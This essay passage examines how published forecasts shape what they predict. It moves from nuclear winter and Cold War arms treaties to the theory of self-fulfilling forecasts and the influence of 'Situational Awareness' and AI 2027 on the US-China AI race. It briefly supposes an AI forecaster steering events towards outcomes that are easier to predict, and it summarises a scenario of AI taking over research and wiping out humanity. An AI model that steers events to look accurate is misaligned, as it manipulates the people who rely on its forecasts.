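There is also a historical case that nuclear winter mattered on both sides of the Iron Curtain, despite its contentious politics, and that historians have been too quick to dismiss it as a political movement. On this view, it gave critics of the arms race a scientific argument that officials had to answer, and it found an audience in the Soviet Union as well as the United States. Hearings and reports in Washington support the claim about the United States, but the claim about the Soviet Union is harder to judge because its government controlled the press and wanted the subject discussed.

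Influence on public debate could have changed policy indirectly, through elections or protests, but it would not by itself have given the two governments the same expectations. An American senator and a Moscow physicist could both fear a nuclear winter while war planners in each country assumed that the other side did not.

### Weapons and treaties as evidence

Statements are the most plentiful evidence but the least reliable, because Reagan, Weinberger and the Soviet press all had something to gain from them. Memoirs and later interviews are somewhat more reliable because the speakers have less to gain, but people tend to remember their past decisions as wiser than they were. Weapons are better evidence because changing them costs money and means giving something up.

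The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 fits a general wish for fewer weapons much better than a plan to protect the climate. Leaders who wanted to rule out a nuclear winter would have tried to get below something like Sagan's threshold. START roughly halved the two countries' deployed strategic warheads, but it still allowed each of them 6,000 under its counting rules, for a total six times the top of Sagan's range.

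Changes in the types of weapons are also hard to attribute to the findings. According to Weinberger, the total explosive power of the American stockpile had already fallen by nearly a factor of four over about 20 years. Rueter and Kalil point out that in the late 1980s the Pentagon still wanted large warheads and had plans to attack cities.

Treaty texts suggest much the same. The preamble to the INF Treaty says that nuclear war "would have devastating consequences for all mankind", but the same words appear in the arms treaties of 1972 and 1979, before the nuclear winter findings. The START preamble makes the same point and adds that a nuclear war cannot be won. Neither preamble mentions smoke or the climate. The INF Treaty's central idea also predates the findings, since Reagan had proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981.

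The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed three months before the INF Treaty, is a much better example of rivals building a treaty around a physical finding than the nuclear weapons treaties are. It names the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, sets limits on them, and requires governments to review those limits at least every four years in light of scientific assessments. Arms negotiators may have thought about the climate without writing it down, since treaties seldom explain everybody's motives.

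The nuclear winter findings probably strengthened Gorbachev's desire to end the arms race, and they gave both governments another reason to say that nuclear war must never happen. They do not seem to have made either government confident about how the other would behave. A 2024 review by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its research for the Pentagon, found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s.

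### The laboratories, the universities and the United Nations

Scientists still disagree about nuclear winter, and Ross argued in October 2025 that they divide by employer. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that a nuclear war would severely disrupt the climate. Researchers at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have tended to stress the uncertainties or find smaller effects. Ross thinks this is partly because their institutions benefit from a strategy that keeps a first strike possible. He also criticises the laboratories for working separately from university scientists, who often don't learn about a laboratory study until it is published.

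The pattern has exceptions. Edward Teller, one of Sagan's fiercest critics, was based at the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California. Yet an internal Livermore study in 1983 found that a full-scale war could cool the continents by up to 30°C, according to a text that Portside (2024) republished. More recently, scientists at two weapons laboratories modelled the same war between India and Pakistan. In 2018 the Los Alamos team found a negligible effect on the climate. In 2020 the Livermore team found a global effect, though a shorter one than some earlier work had suggested.

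A study's funding does not always predict its conclusion either. The agency that runs the weapons laboratories also paid for the National Academies' 2025 review, which took neither side. Employers probably influence which questions scientists ask and which uncertainties they emphasise, but they do not fully determine the results.

Some scientists still doubt that a rival country would take the findings seriously. In 2023 Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, told the National Academies committee that the United States was "science-driven" and that other nations were not. Weinberger had raised a similar doubt about the Soviet Union nearly 40 years earlier. Ross replies that Gorbachev took nuclear winter far more seriously than the Reagan administration did, and that China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote for a new United Nations study of the effects of nuclear war.

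In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly approved a study of the physical and social effects of nuclear war, from local to global. The United States abstained, and Britain, France and Russia voted against it. An international scientific panel should report in 2027. The study will be the first by the United Nations on the environmental effects of nuclear war since 1988.

China's vote is welcome but fairly weak evidence of what its leaders believe. China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia and has promised never to use them first, so a report on the dangers of a massive first strike would embarrass it less. The panel may produce excellent science, but it starts without the support of the United States and Russia, whose arsenals matter most. It would be a better sign of the panel's influence if one of them supplied data on the flammable material in its cities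 or let its weapons scientists run their models with the panel's inputs.

### Records that could settle the question

To test the stronger claims about the 1980s, historians would need documents, ideally ones in which an official cites the findings and then changes a number, such as the warheads assigned to targets near cities. On the American side, they could look in the instructions to arms negotiators and in revisions to the war plan after 1983. A new war-plan option designed to limit smoke would show that planners took the science seriously, though it would support the hawks' reading more than Sagan's.

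In Moscow, the obvious records to check first are notes from Velikhov's briefings and from the Politburo's discussions before the talks with Reagan. If Gorbachev's advisers used nuclear winter to win an argument with the generals, their papers should show it. If it appears only in drafts of speeches for foreign audiences, the CIA was probably right about why the Soviets used it.

The CIA suggested looking at food supplies for evidence of what the Soviets believed about nuclear winter. Soviet civil defence planned for people to survive on their own for about 30 days, when fallout would be most dangerous, but a nuclear winter would require supplies for about a year. A large increase in grain reserves after 1983 would have been expensive and, if unannounced, of little use as propaganda. Records of those reserves, along with the reasons officials gave for any change, could therefore be better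 evidence of Soviet beliefs than more speeches.

Evidence that each side knew what the other believed would be harder to find. Later American intelligence estimates might contain it, if analysts noticed a change in Soviet planning under Gorbachev and told the White House that Soviet leaders now also feared the effects of nuclear war on the climate. Soviet intelligence reports on Weinberger's Pentagon would be just as valuable.

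## Whether a forecast can stay accurate once its readers react

Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, described in a 1928 thesis a regress in which each corrected forecast provokes a new reaction. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not predict the economy.

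### The answer of 1954

Two 1954 papers argued that a public forecast can be accurate even when readers react to it. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a poll may help the leader (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing candidate (an underdog effect).

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used a response function R, which gives the actual outcome R(P) after someone publishes the forecast P. If publishing an 80 per cent chance of an event leads people to act so that the real chance becomes 40 per cent, then R(0.8) = 0.4. A forecast is self-consistent if it stays correct after readers react, so that R(P) = P. They showed that at least one such forecast exists if R is bounded and continuous. Bounded means that the outcome stays within fixed limits, as a probability must, and continuous means that a tiny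 change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

The proof uses a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which is easy to picture when the forecast is a single number. The graph is a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1. Self-consistent forecasts lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right, where the two are equal. R is a line from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because the outcome can't be less than 0, and ends on or below it, because the outcome can't be more than 1. If the line has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

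R(P) − P is at least 0 when P = 0 and at most 0 when P = 1, so if R is continuous, R(P) = P for some P from 0 to 1. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to forecasts made up of several numbers, such as a separate probability for each of the next ten years.

The theorem guarantees that at least one self-consistent forecast exists, but it doesn't show how to find one, how many there are, or whether the outcome is good. Three examples with made-up numbers show how much the answers depend on the shape of R. In each, P is the published chance that somebody will build a dangerous AI system within five years.

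### An alarm that lowers the risk

Suppose first that the real risk is R(P) = 0.8 − 0.5P, where P is the risk the experts publish. If they publish a risk of zero, or publish nothing, the real risk is 80 per cent. Each 10 percentage points of published risk prompts governments and companies to take precautions that lower the real risk by 5 points.

Suppose readers respond to a published forecast P by taking precautions, so that the real chance of the event becomes 0.8 − 0.5P. Experts who ignored this response would publish 0.8, and the precautions would cut the real chance to 0.4. If the experts then published 0.4, people would take fewer precautions and the chance would rise to 0.6. Publishing 0.6 gives 0.5, publishing 0.5 gives 0.55, and publishing 0.55 gives 0.525. Each error is half the size of the one before and in the opposite direction, so the revisions converge on the solution of P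 = 0.8 − 0.5P, which is about 0.533.

Real revisions would probably go less smoothly, because readers who had watched the experts move from 80 per cent to 40 and back up to 60 might stop listening, which would change R. Experts who know R can avoid this by calculating the answer first and publishing only 0.533. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, made a similar point when they corrected the philosopher Roger Buck, who had taken their theorem to mean that a forecaster publishes a series of false predictions and eventually reaches one that matches what the public does.

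R is hard to know, though. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know both how far people will believe the forecast and how they behave when they do. If readers gave the experts' figure only half the weight, R would be 0.8 − 0.25P and the self-consistent forecast would be 0.64. Experts who wrongly expected full belief would publish 0.533, and the real chance would be about 0.667.

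The accurate forecast also leaves the world in more danger than the inaccurate one. The risk is 53 per cent if the experts publish 0.533, but falls to 40 per cent if they publish 0.8. However, they could honestly publish 0.8 only as a conditional warning.

### A forecast that can start a race

Now suppose a high forecast convinces each government that its rival is about to build the system, so each hurries to build it first. If P is 0.4 or less, neither is alarmed and the real chance is 0.2. If P is 0.6 or more, both race and the real chance is 0.9. Between those values, the real chance rises linearly, by 3.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in P.

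Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.9 are both self-consistent. A forecast of 0.48, on the slope, is also self-consistent, because 0.2 + 3.5 × (0.48 − 0.40) = 0.48, but it is unstable. If the experts are slightly off and publish 0.49, the real chance is 0.515. If they revise to 0.515, the chance becomes about 0.6, and the next revision takes it to 0.9. If they start at 0.47, their revisions fall to 0.2 instead.

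Both 0.2 and 0.9 are stable, and whichever the experts publish will be right. Experts who care only about accuracy therefore have no reason to choose one over the other, although one means a fairly safe world and the other a very dangerous one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with a newspaper whose AI predicts the chance of a bank run. Given how its readers react, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all be correct. Moore's law may have been a happier example of an equilibrium that people helped to choose by believing in it.

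Paying forecasters for accuracy could make matters worse. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Experts who publish 0.2 can expect a score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If they publish 0.9, they can expect 0.09, because an event that is nearly certain is easier to predict. Experts who cared only about their score would therefore publish 0.9 and start the race.

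Under this kind of score, a forecaster who can't affect the event does best by reporting exactly what they believe. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this generally stops being true once the forecast affects the event. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecast was often wrong by more than 5 to 10 per cent. For yes-or-no questions, they could design scores that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as they liked to a self-consistent one, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. They proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Even a perfectly designed score of this kind would not help the experts choose between 0.2 and 0.9.

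### A threshold for action

In the last example, both governments pause AI development if P is at least 0.5 and carry on otherwise. The chance of a dangerous system is 0.8 if they carry on and 0.2 if they pause. No forecast can be right, because any forecast below 0.5 makes the chance 0.8 and any forecast of 0.5 or more makes it 0.2. The theorem doesn't apply because the line for R jumps from above the diagonal to below it at 0.5. Experts who kept revising their forecast to match the resulting chance would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

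A treaty clause such as "pause if the experts put the risk at 50 per cent or more" would make the two governments' own experts wrong every time. This is awkward for diplomats, because the clause sounds sensible.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, found that randomising the forecast partly solves this problem. If the experts toss a coin and publish either 0.49 or 0.51, their average forecast is 0.5. The real chance is 0.8 half the time and 0.2 the other half, so it also averages 0.5. Perdomo proved that forecasters can learn to match averages this way for many groups of cases at once, however abruptly people respond. They need many examples, since halving the error takes about four times as much data.

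But each of these forecasts is wrong by about 30 points, and only their average is right. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) defines calibration as a close match between forecasts and average frequencies. That standard is reasonable for a weather forecaster with thousands of days to average over, but not for experts who make one forecast about one event. Governments would also be unlikely to let a coin toss decide whether they paused.

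### Why a few large actors matter

Critics of Simon objected that real choices are never continuous. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert complained that Simon had used continuous variables where they didn't belong, and the cosmologist John Barrow wrote that Brouwer's theorem can't apply to discrete things such as choices. Aubert also doubted that mathematics alone could establish facts about society, even about what is possible, and thought Simon's proof redundant because published election forecasts had already come true.

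In a large electorate, the objection makes little practical difference. Suppose several actors have equal influence over the risk from AI, and each takes precautions once P reaches its own threshold. The thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and if all the actors take precautions, the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.2. R then falls in steps as P rises, and the best available forecast is 0.5.

| Number of equal actors | Cut in risk when one acts | Error of the best forecast |
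| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.055 | 0.027 |
| 1,001 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |

The forecast is wrong by 0.03 percentage points when there are 1,001 actors, which is too little to notice, and by 10 points when there are three. The case with one actor is the same as the threshold example. Two governments that will only pause together count as one actor.

AI development is much closer to the top of this table than an election is. Two governments and a handful of companies make most of the important decisions, so the outcome can change a lot if one of them changes its mind. They also watch one another, and a government deciding whether to race cares far more about its rival's choice than a voter usually does about any one stranger's. If a forecast leads one government to race and the other follows, R rises steeply, as in the race example.

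A government's response to a forecast can be gradual, because ministries disagree, legislatures delay, and most policies can be made stronger or weaker. If a forecast rises from 30 to 35 per cent, a government might slightly tighten export controls or slightly increase its research budget, and R could be quite smooth over that range. A jump is more likely with all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to sign a treaty or launch a crash programme, and a joint forecast would probably matter most for those.

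One reply to Aubert and Barrow is that a choice can be all or nothing while its probability changes smoothly. The essay *Fixed points and free will* describes an agent that reads a list of probabilities for its own next action, then chooses at random with probabilities that depend on that list. If they vary continuously with the list, Brouwer's theorem applies again and guarantees that at least one forecast stays accurate after the agent reads it.

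This would make a self-consistent forecast possible in the threshold example if the experts didn't know exactly where the threshold was. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. As far as they can tell, the risk then falls smoothly from 0.8 to 0.2 as P crosses that range, and 0.5 is self-consistent. The experts could honestly publish 0.5, but the ministers know their own threshold, so they would see that the real chance was either 0.8 or 0.2 and would have little use for the forecast.

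Forecasters also cannot assume that R is well behaved just because the people behind it are. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, revisited Grunberg and Modigliani's question using a model of traders who face uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. Jordan modeled markets rather than governments, but his result suggests that using more evidence in a public forecast could make it harder to keep the forecast accurate.

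### Hermits and trackers

Whether a forecast tends to defeat or fulfil itself depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing between two roads are hermits, because each wants the road the others avoid. Bank depositors are trackers, because each wants to withdraw money only if the others are about to.

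In Palacio-Vera's model, everyone makes a yes-or-no choice, sees what the others did, and corrects some fraction α of the error in their own expectation. If everyone is a hermit and α is less than 1, behaviour swings less and less until it settles at a level that depends on people's incentives. A forecaster who can work out that level can publish it and eventually be right, even if people only partly believe it. If α equals 1, so that everyone corrects the whole error each time, the swings never shrink. Adding some trackers reduces the swings, and with equal numbers of hermits and trackers, behaviour settles after one correction.

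If everyone is a tracker, almost any forecast comes true as long as people fully believe it. If they only partly believe it, it can fail. Suppose a forecaster announces that seven eighths of people will cooperate, knowing that the actual share will be half of whatever figure is announced. The public forecast is false, but the forecaster's private forecast of seven sixteenths is correct.

A government could be a hermit, a tracker, or both. It acts as a hermit if it takes precautions when others seem careless and relaxes when they seem careful, and as a tracker if it races because its rival is racing. The alarm example assumes mostly hermit behaviour, and the race example mostly tracker behaviour. A government may respond as a hermit to the forecast "AI will be dangerous" and as a tracker to "your rival will have it by 2031", even if both forecasts rest on the same evidence.

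Palacio-Vera's reassuring results about hermits are hard to apply to AI. The model assumes that each person is too small to affect the outcome and that nothing special happens when the number of cooperators crosses a threshold. Neither assumption holds for two great powers. The results also depend on several rounds of error and correction, and there may be no second round if somebody builds a dangerous AI system.

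### What machine learning adds

Machine-learning researchers have the same problem on a smaller scale and with far more data. If a bank's model predicts that a borrower is likely to default, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. The bank later retrains the model on data that the old model helped to create. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data that results from its use would give the same model again, which is the equivalent of a self-consistent forecast.

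"Performative Prediction" also proves that retraining converges to a stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is how much the data shift when the model changes, β is how strongly the calculation used in training responds to a shift in the data, and γ is how sharply error rises as the model moves away from the best fit. Under this condition there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. Without the condition, retraining can fail to settle.

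For a single probability with a squared-error score, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that the real chance changes by less than one point for each one-point change in the forecast. In the alarm example it changes by half a point, which is why the errors halved each time. In the steep part of the race example it changes by 3.5 points, and at a threshold it jumps. Perdomo and colleagues give a threshold example in which retraining alternates endlessly between 1 and 0.

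In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest, which lets them reach a stable point in a wider range of problems. A simple case shows why this can help. If R(P) = 1 − P, a forecaster who starts at 0.8 and always publishes the last outcome will alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. A forecaster who publishes the average of the last forecast and the last outcome goes to 0.5 and stays there. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews several other methods, including one for forecasters who are unsure what the data will look like. According to the review, some of these methods may favour models with less variable data, which could introduce bias.

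A stable forecast can still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) discusses an example in which the usual methods settle on the worst model available. The same thing happens with a single probability if publishing a forecast P makes the real chance of the event R(P) = 0.1 + 0.8P. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, and revisions lead steadily towards it, but its expected squared error is 0.25, the largest possible here. Publishing 0 would lower the real chance to 0.1, and publishing 1 would raise it to 0.9, with an expected error of only 0.1 in either case.

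Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say a forecaster can improve a prediction by learning (predicting present conditions better) or by steering (pushing events towards something easier to predict). They compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a forecaster sees there never contradict the forecast. An AI forecaster that relied only on its track record could not tell a good stable point from a bad one, and might be tempted to steer towards whichever was more certain.

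The convergence results are encouraging for banks and video websites, which make thousands of predictions and can retrain every month, but they are much less useful for AI forecasts. With almost all of these methods, the forecaster learns about R by publishing a forecast and watching what happens, and experts can hardly publish trial forecasts about AI to see which ones start a race.

### What experts would need to measure

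To know which example is closest to the truth, experts would need to estimate how governments and companies would act at different values of P, and how much those actions would change the risk. They would learn very little from the outcome. If they published 0.48 and nobody built a dangerous system in the next five years, R could still have any of the three shapes. They would learn more, and sooner, from spending, laws and chip orders. Past reactions to published forecasts already provide some evidence of this kind.

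Experiments that show forecasts to officials could also give different groups different numbers. If the choices of a group that read 30 per cent implied a real risk of 65 per cent, and those of a group that read 50 per cent implied 55 per cent, the risk would fall by half a point for each point added to the forecast, as in the alarm example. Turning choices into risks would require a technical estimate, for instance of how much a licensing rule would delay a dangerous system, and that estimate could easily be less certain than the survey.

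The researchers would need to test many values, not just two, especially round numbers such as 50 per cent, where officials are likely to have thresholds. In the race example, people who read 10 per cent would behave the same way as people who read 30 per cent, so researchers who tested only those two values might conclude that forecasts have no effect. It would also help to know whether different governments' and companies' thresholds are spread out or bunched together, because bunched thresholds make R jump.

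The effect of publication would be the hardest thing to reproduce. An official who reads a number in a private survey learns something about AI, but one who reads it in a joint report also learns that the rival government has read it. For a government that behaves like a tracker, this may matter more than the number. Joint exercises with officials from both countries would come closer to the real situation, although each delegation would have reasons to appear calmer, or more determined, than its government was.

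## How published AI forecasts have affected companies and governments

Two American AI forecasts have reached powerful readers, whose reactions provide some evidence of how such forecasts affect governments and companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. A small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025.

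When a government or company does what a forecast predicted, the forecast may have caused the decision. But its leaders may have already decided and used the forecast to justify themselves, or they and the forecaster may have reacted to the same thing, such as a surprisingly good new model. These explanations can overlap. For example, a plan that somebody already favoured may win approval only because a forecast makes it sound urgent.

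### "Situational Awareness" and the money that followed

Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would arrive by 2027, with superintelligence soon after. He wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, in a passage that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes as a good summary of the case for racing. He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on data centres and power supply to stay ahead of China. He also thought a healthy lead would make AI safer, because the country could use part of that lead to work on safety without being overtaken.

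Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Five months after his essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, but the idea was much older. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The commission could have taken the idea from Aschenbrenner, from the companies, or from the history of the atomic bomb.

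The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described Aschenbrenner's essay as "widely read in policy circles", but that doesn't show who read it or what they did afterwards. The essay's effect on investors is clearer. Shortly after publishing it, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP. Transformer reported that the fund was managing over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Investors probably would not have trusted such a young researcher with that much money without the essay.

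The fund is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centres. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project that President Trump endorsed, as an example of excitement about AGI leading to new buildings and power lines. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025, seven months after the essay. But the companies' earlier plans had already influenced the essay. Journalists reported in March 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion data centre of the same name, and Aschenbrenner used that report as evidence for his forecast.

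### Policies that came before the forecasts

The order of events rules out some claims about what the two forecasts caused.

| Date | Event | Forecasts already published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | China sets a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 | Neither |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips | Neither |
| November 2024 | The commission recommends a government AGI programme | "Situational Awareness" |
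| January 2025 | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate | "Situational Awareness" |
| July 2025 | The Trump administration publishes an AI plan called "Winning the Race" and agrees to resume some chip sales to China | Both |

An expectation of AGI may have helped cause the 2022 chip controls, although neither publication can have done so. Transformer, drawing on a report in *Wired*, traces the controls to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. The Biden administration officially justified the controls by citing China's use of chips in weapons and surveillance. After ChatGPT appeared, three ideas became popular in Washington: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage. If these ideas shaped policy, it may have been mainly because people who already believed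 them took jobs in government.

The Trump administration still described AI development as a race, but it changed the definition of winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, wanted the world to run on American technology, which was a reason to export chips. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the resumed chip sales angered national security experts in Washington, even though the administration's plan promised victory over China.

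The chip restrictions loosened under officials who did not expect AGI soon, which is useful evidence that the forecast had been part of the reason for them. Lobbying by Nvidia, which makes the chips, is another plausible explanation. Talk of a race continued under officials who rejected the forecast, so it seems to work well as a justification without the forecast.

Companies have used the AI race with China to justify many requests. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI." The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's suggestions for the Trump administration's AI plan, including one in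 every policy proposal. Some of these people may sincerely fear China, but that fear probably isn't the reason for all of the requests, which include loosening copyright law, building data centres and buying more AI for the government.

### Who read AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over AI research. China steals one of its models, and the two countries race to develop AI. AI wipes out humanity in one ending, while in the other an oversight committee votes to slow down and the future goes very well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who led the project, told an interviewer that AI systems would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so".

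*AI 2027* described its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and said it aimed for accuracy. In a footnote, its authors denied trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and said they hoped the events would not happen. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, objected that such a smooth and detailed story makes its events seem inevitable. She said Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, had told her that he didn't expect to influence events very much and that policy proposals would make more sense once people saw where things were heading. Huang thought he underrated his influence.

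The scenario's best-known reader is Vice President JD Vance, who told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some people considered this a success for the scenario, since a vice president had treated a pause as a possibility. Others thought he had mainly learned to fear China. It is impossible to tell from the interview who is right, because nobody had asked Vance the same question before he read the scenario.

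The AI Futures Project has also turned the scenario into a four-hour game, which it had run more than 30 times when it wrote its *About Us* page. Players have included congressional staffers and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The game starts in April 2027, after an American company has built a superhuman AI programmer and China has stolen it. Players therefore get more practice at responding to a race than at preventing one. They may still learn why a race is dangerous, since a few games have ended in a world war.

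AI researchers have also influenced forecasts. *AI 2027* drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises with hundreds of people, and hundreds reviewed its text. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, and so can make the same mistakes. If an OpenAI researcher acts in line with *AI 2027*, the reason may be that the forecast reflected what such researchers already expected.

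### Dates that moved later and then earlier

The AI Futures Project later pushed back its forecast dates. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that AGI wasn't coming in 2027 and that American policy had been built on a fantasy. According to Marcus, Krishnan was annoyed at having been misled.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland again moved their forecasts earlier (Kokotajlo 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). One forecast was for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work also moved about a year and a half earlier. The main reason was that AI agents had improved at long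 programming tasks faster than the two forecasters had expected.

Marcus, who is thanked on the *AI 2027* website for reviewing the scenario, had called such scenarios "practically marketing materials" for companies that are raising money, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. His criticism is about the scenario's effect, so Kokotajlo's good intentions don't answer it. The gloomy ending doesn't either, because investors may be drawn to a technology powerful enough to be frightening. But Marcus gives no example of an investor who put in money because of *AI 2027*. Investors also had more direct evidence from Anthropic's programming tool, which by early February 2026, nine months after its release, was earning revenue at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year. That growth could have persuaded investors and forecasters independently of each other.

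### Whether talk of a race creates one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of an AI race could encourage people to neglect safety and could increase the risk of conflict. They accepted that the talk reflected real changes, including China's ambitions and companies' competition for scarce researchers. In his 2025 essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and called the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction. He reasoned that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he thought the companies racing to AGI were mostly American and racing one another.

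Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China wanted AI mainly for economic growth. They wrote that most of the government's influential advisers doubted present methods would be enough for AGI, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Later evidence fits this view. Transformer found no mention of AGI in the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for using AI across the economy. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths" for AGI. However, public plans might not reveal a secret programme, and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped write the research behind Transformer's article, so the two accounts are not independent.

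Even if the AI race is fictional, it could become real, much as expecting a war helps cause it in Merton's example. If American officials cut off China's supply of chips because they believe it is racing, China may spend more on making its own, and the officials can then cite that spending as proof that they were right. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's responses as a "snowball effect". This is good evidence that the two governments react to each other's policies, but China would probably have responded to the controls even if nobody had forecast AGI.

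There is little direct evidence of how people in China react to American talk of an AI race. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the US government released its "Winning the Race" plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. One Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. American rhetoric could plausibly weaken restraint in China in this way, but this is one person's remark, and it was about a government plan rather than a forecast. Chinese officials do not seem to have commented publicly on either "Situational Awareness" or *AI 2027*.

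The usual reply is that the competition came first. In 2017, Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China announced its goal for 2030, according to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019). *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) criticised the race narrative but said that a race had long existed in practice. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats the race to AGI as part of a wider strategic competition. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* reports that many people who favour racing believe China would race whatever the United States did.

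The two sides partly mean different things by "race". Governments were clearly competing for better AI, more chips and more influence long before 2024. Racing to reach AGI first, in the belief that the winner will dominate the world, is a different kind of competition, and the evidence for it is much stronger in America than in China. The early rivalry therefore doesn't refute Ó hÉigeartaigh. But if China still isn't racing to AGI after nearly a decade of American warnings, the prediction has been slow to become self-fulfilling. A shortage of advanced chips may be part of the reason, in which case the warnings could have more effect once China has enough of them.

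American leaders were still talking about a race in late 2026. In August Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and in September Trump said the country was ahead of China and would stay ahead, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Both men appealed to rivalry without giving a date for AGI. There were also some signs of restraint. Transformer reported earlier that year that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leading the American side. Yet Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

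### An experiment on people who think AI has predicted them

Laboratory evidence can show more clearly that a prediction caused a choice. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 people, using a version of a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's paradox. In the main version, Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the participant would take both. Participants knew that the prediction was final, but not what it was. Taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B held.

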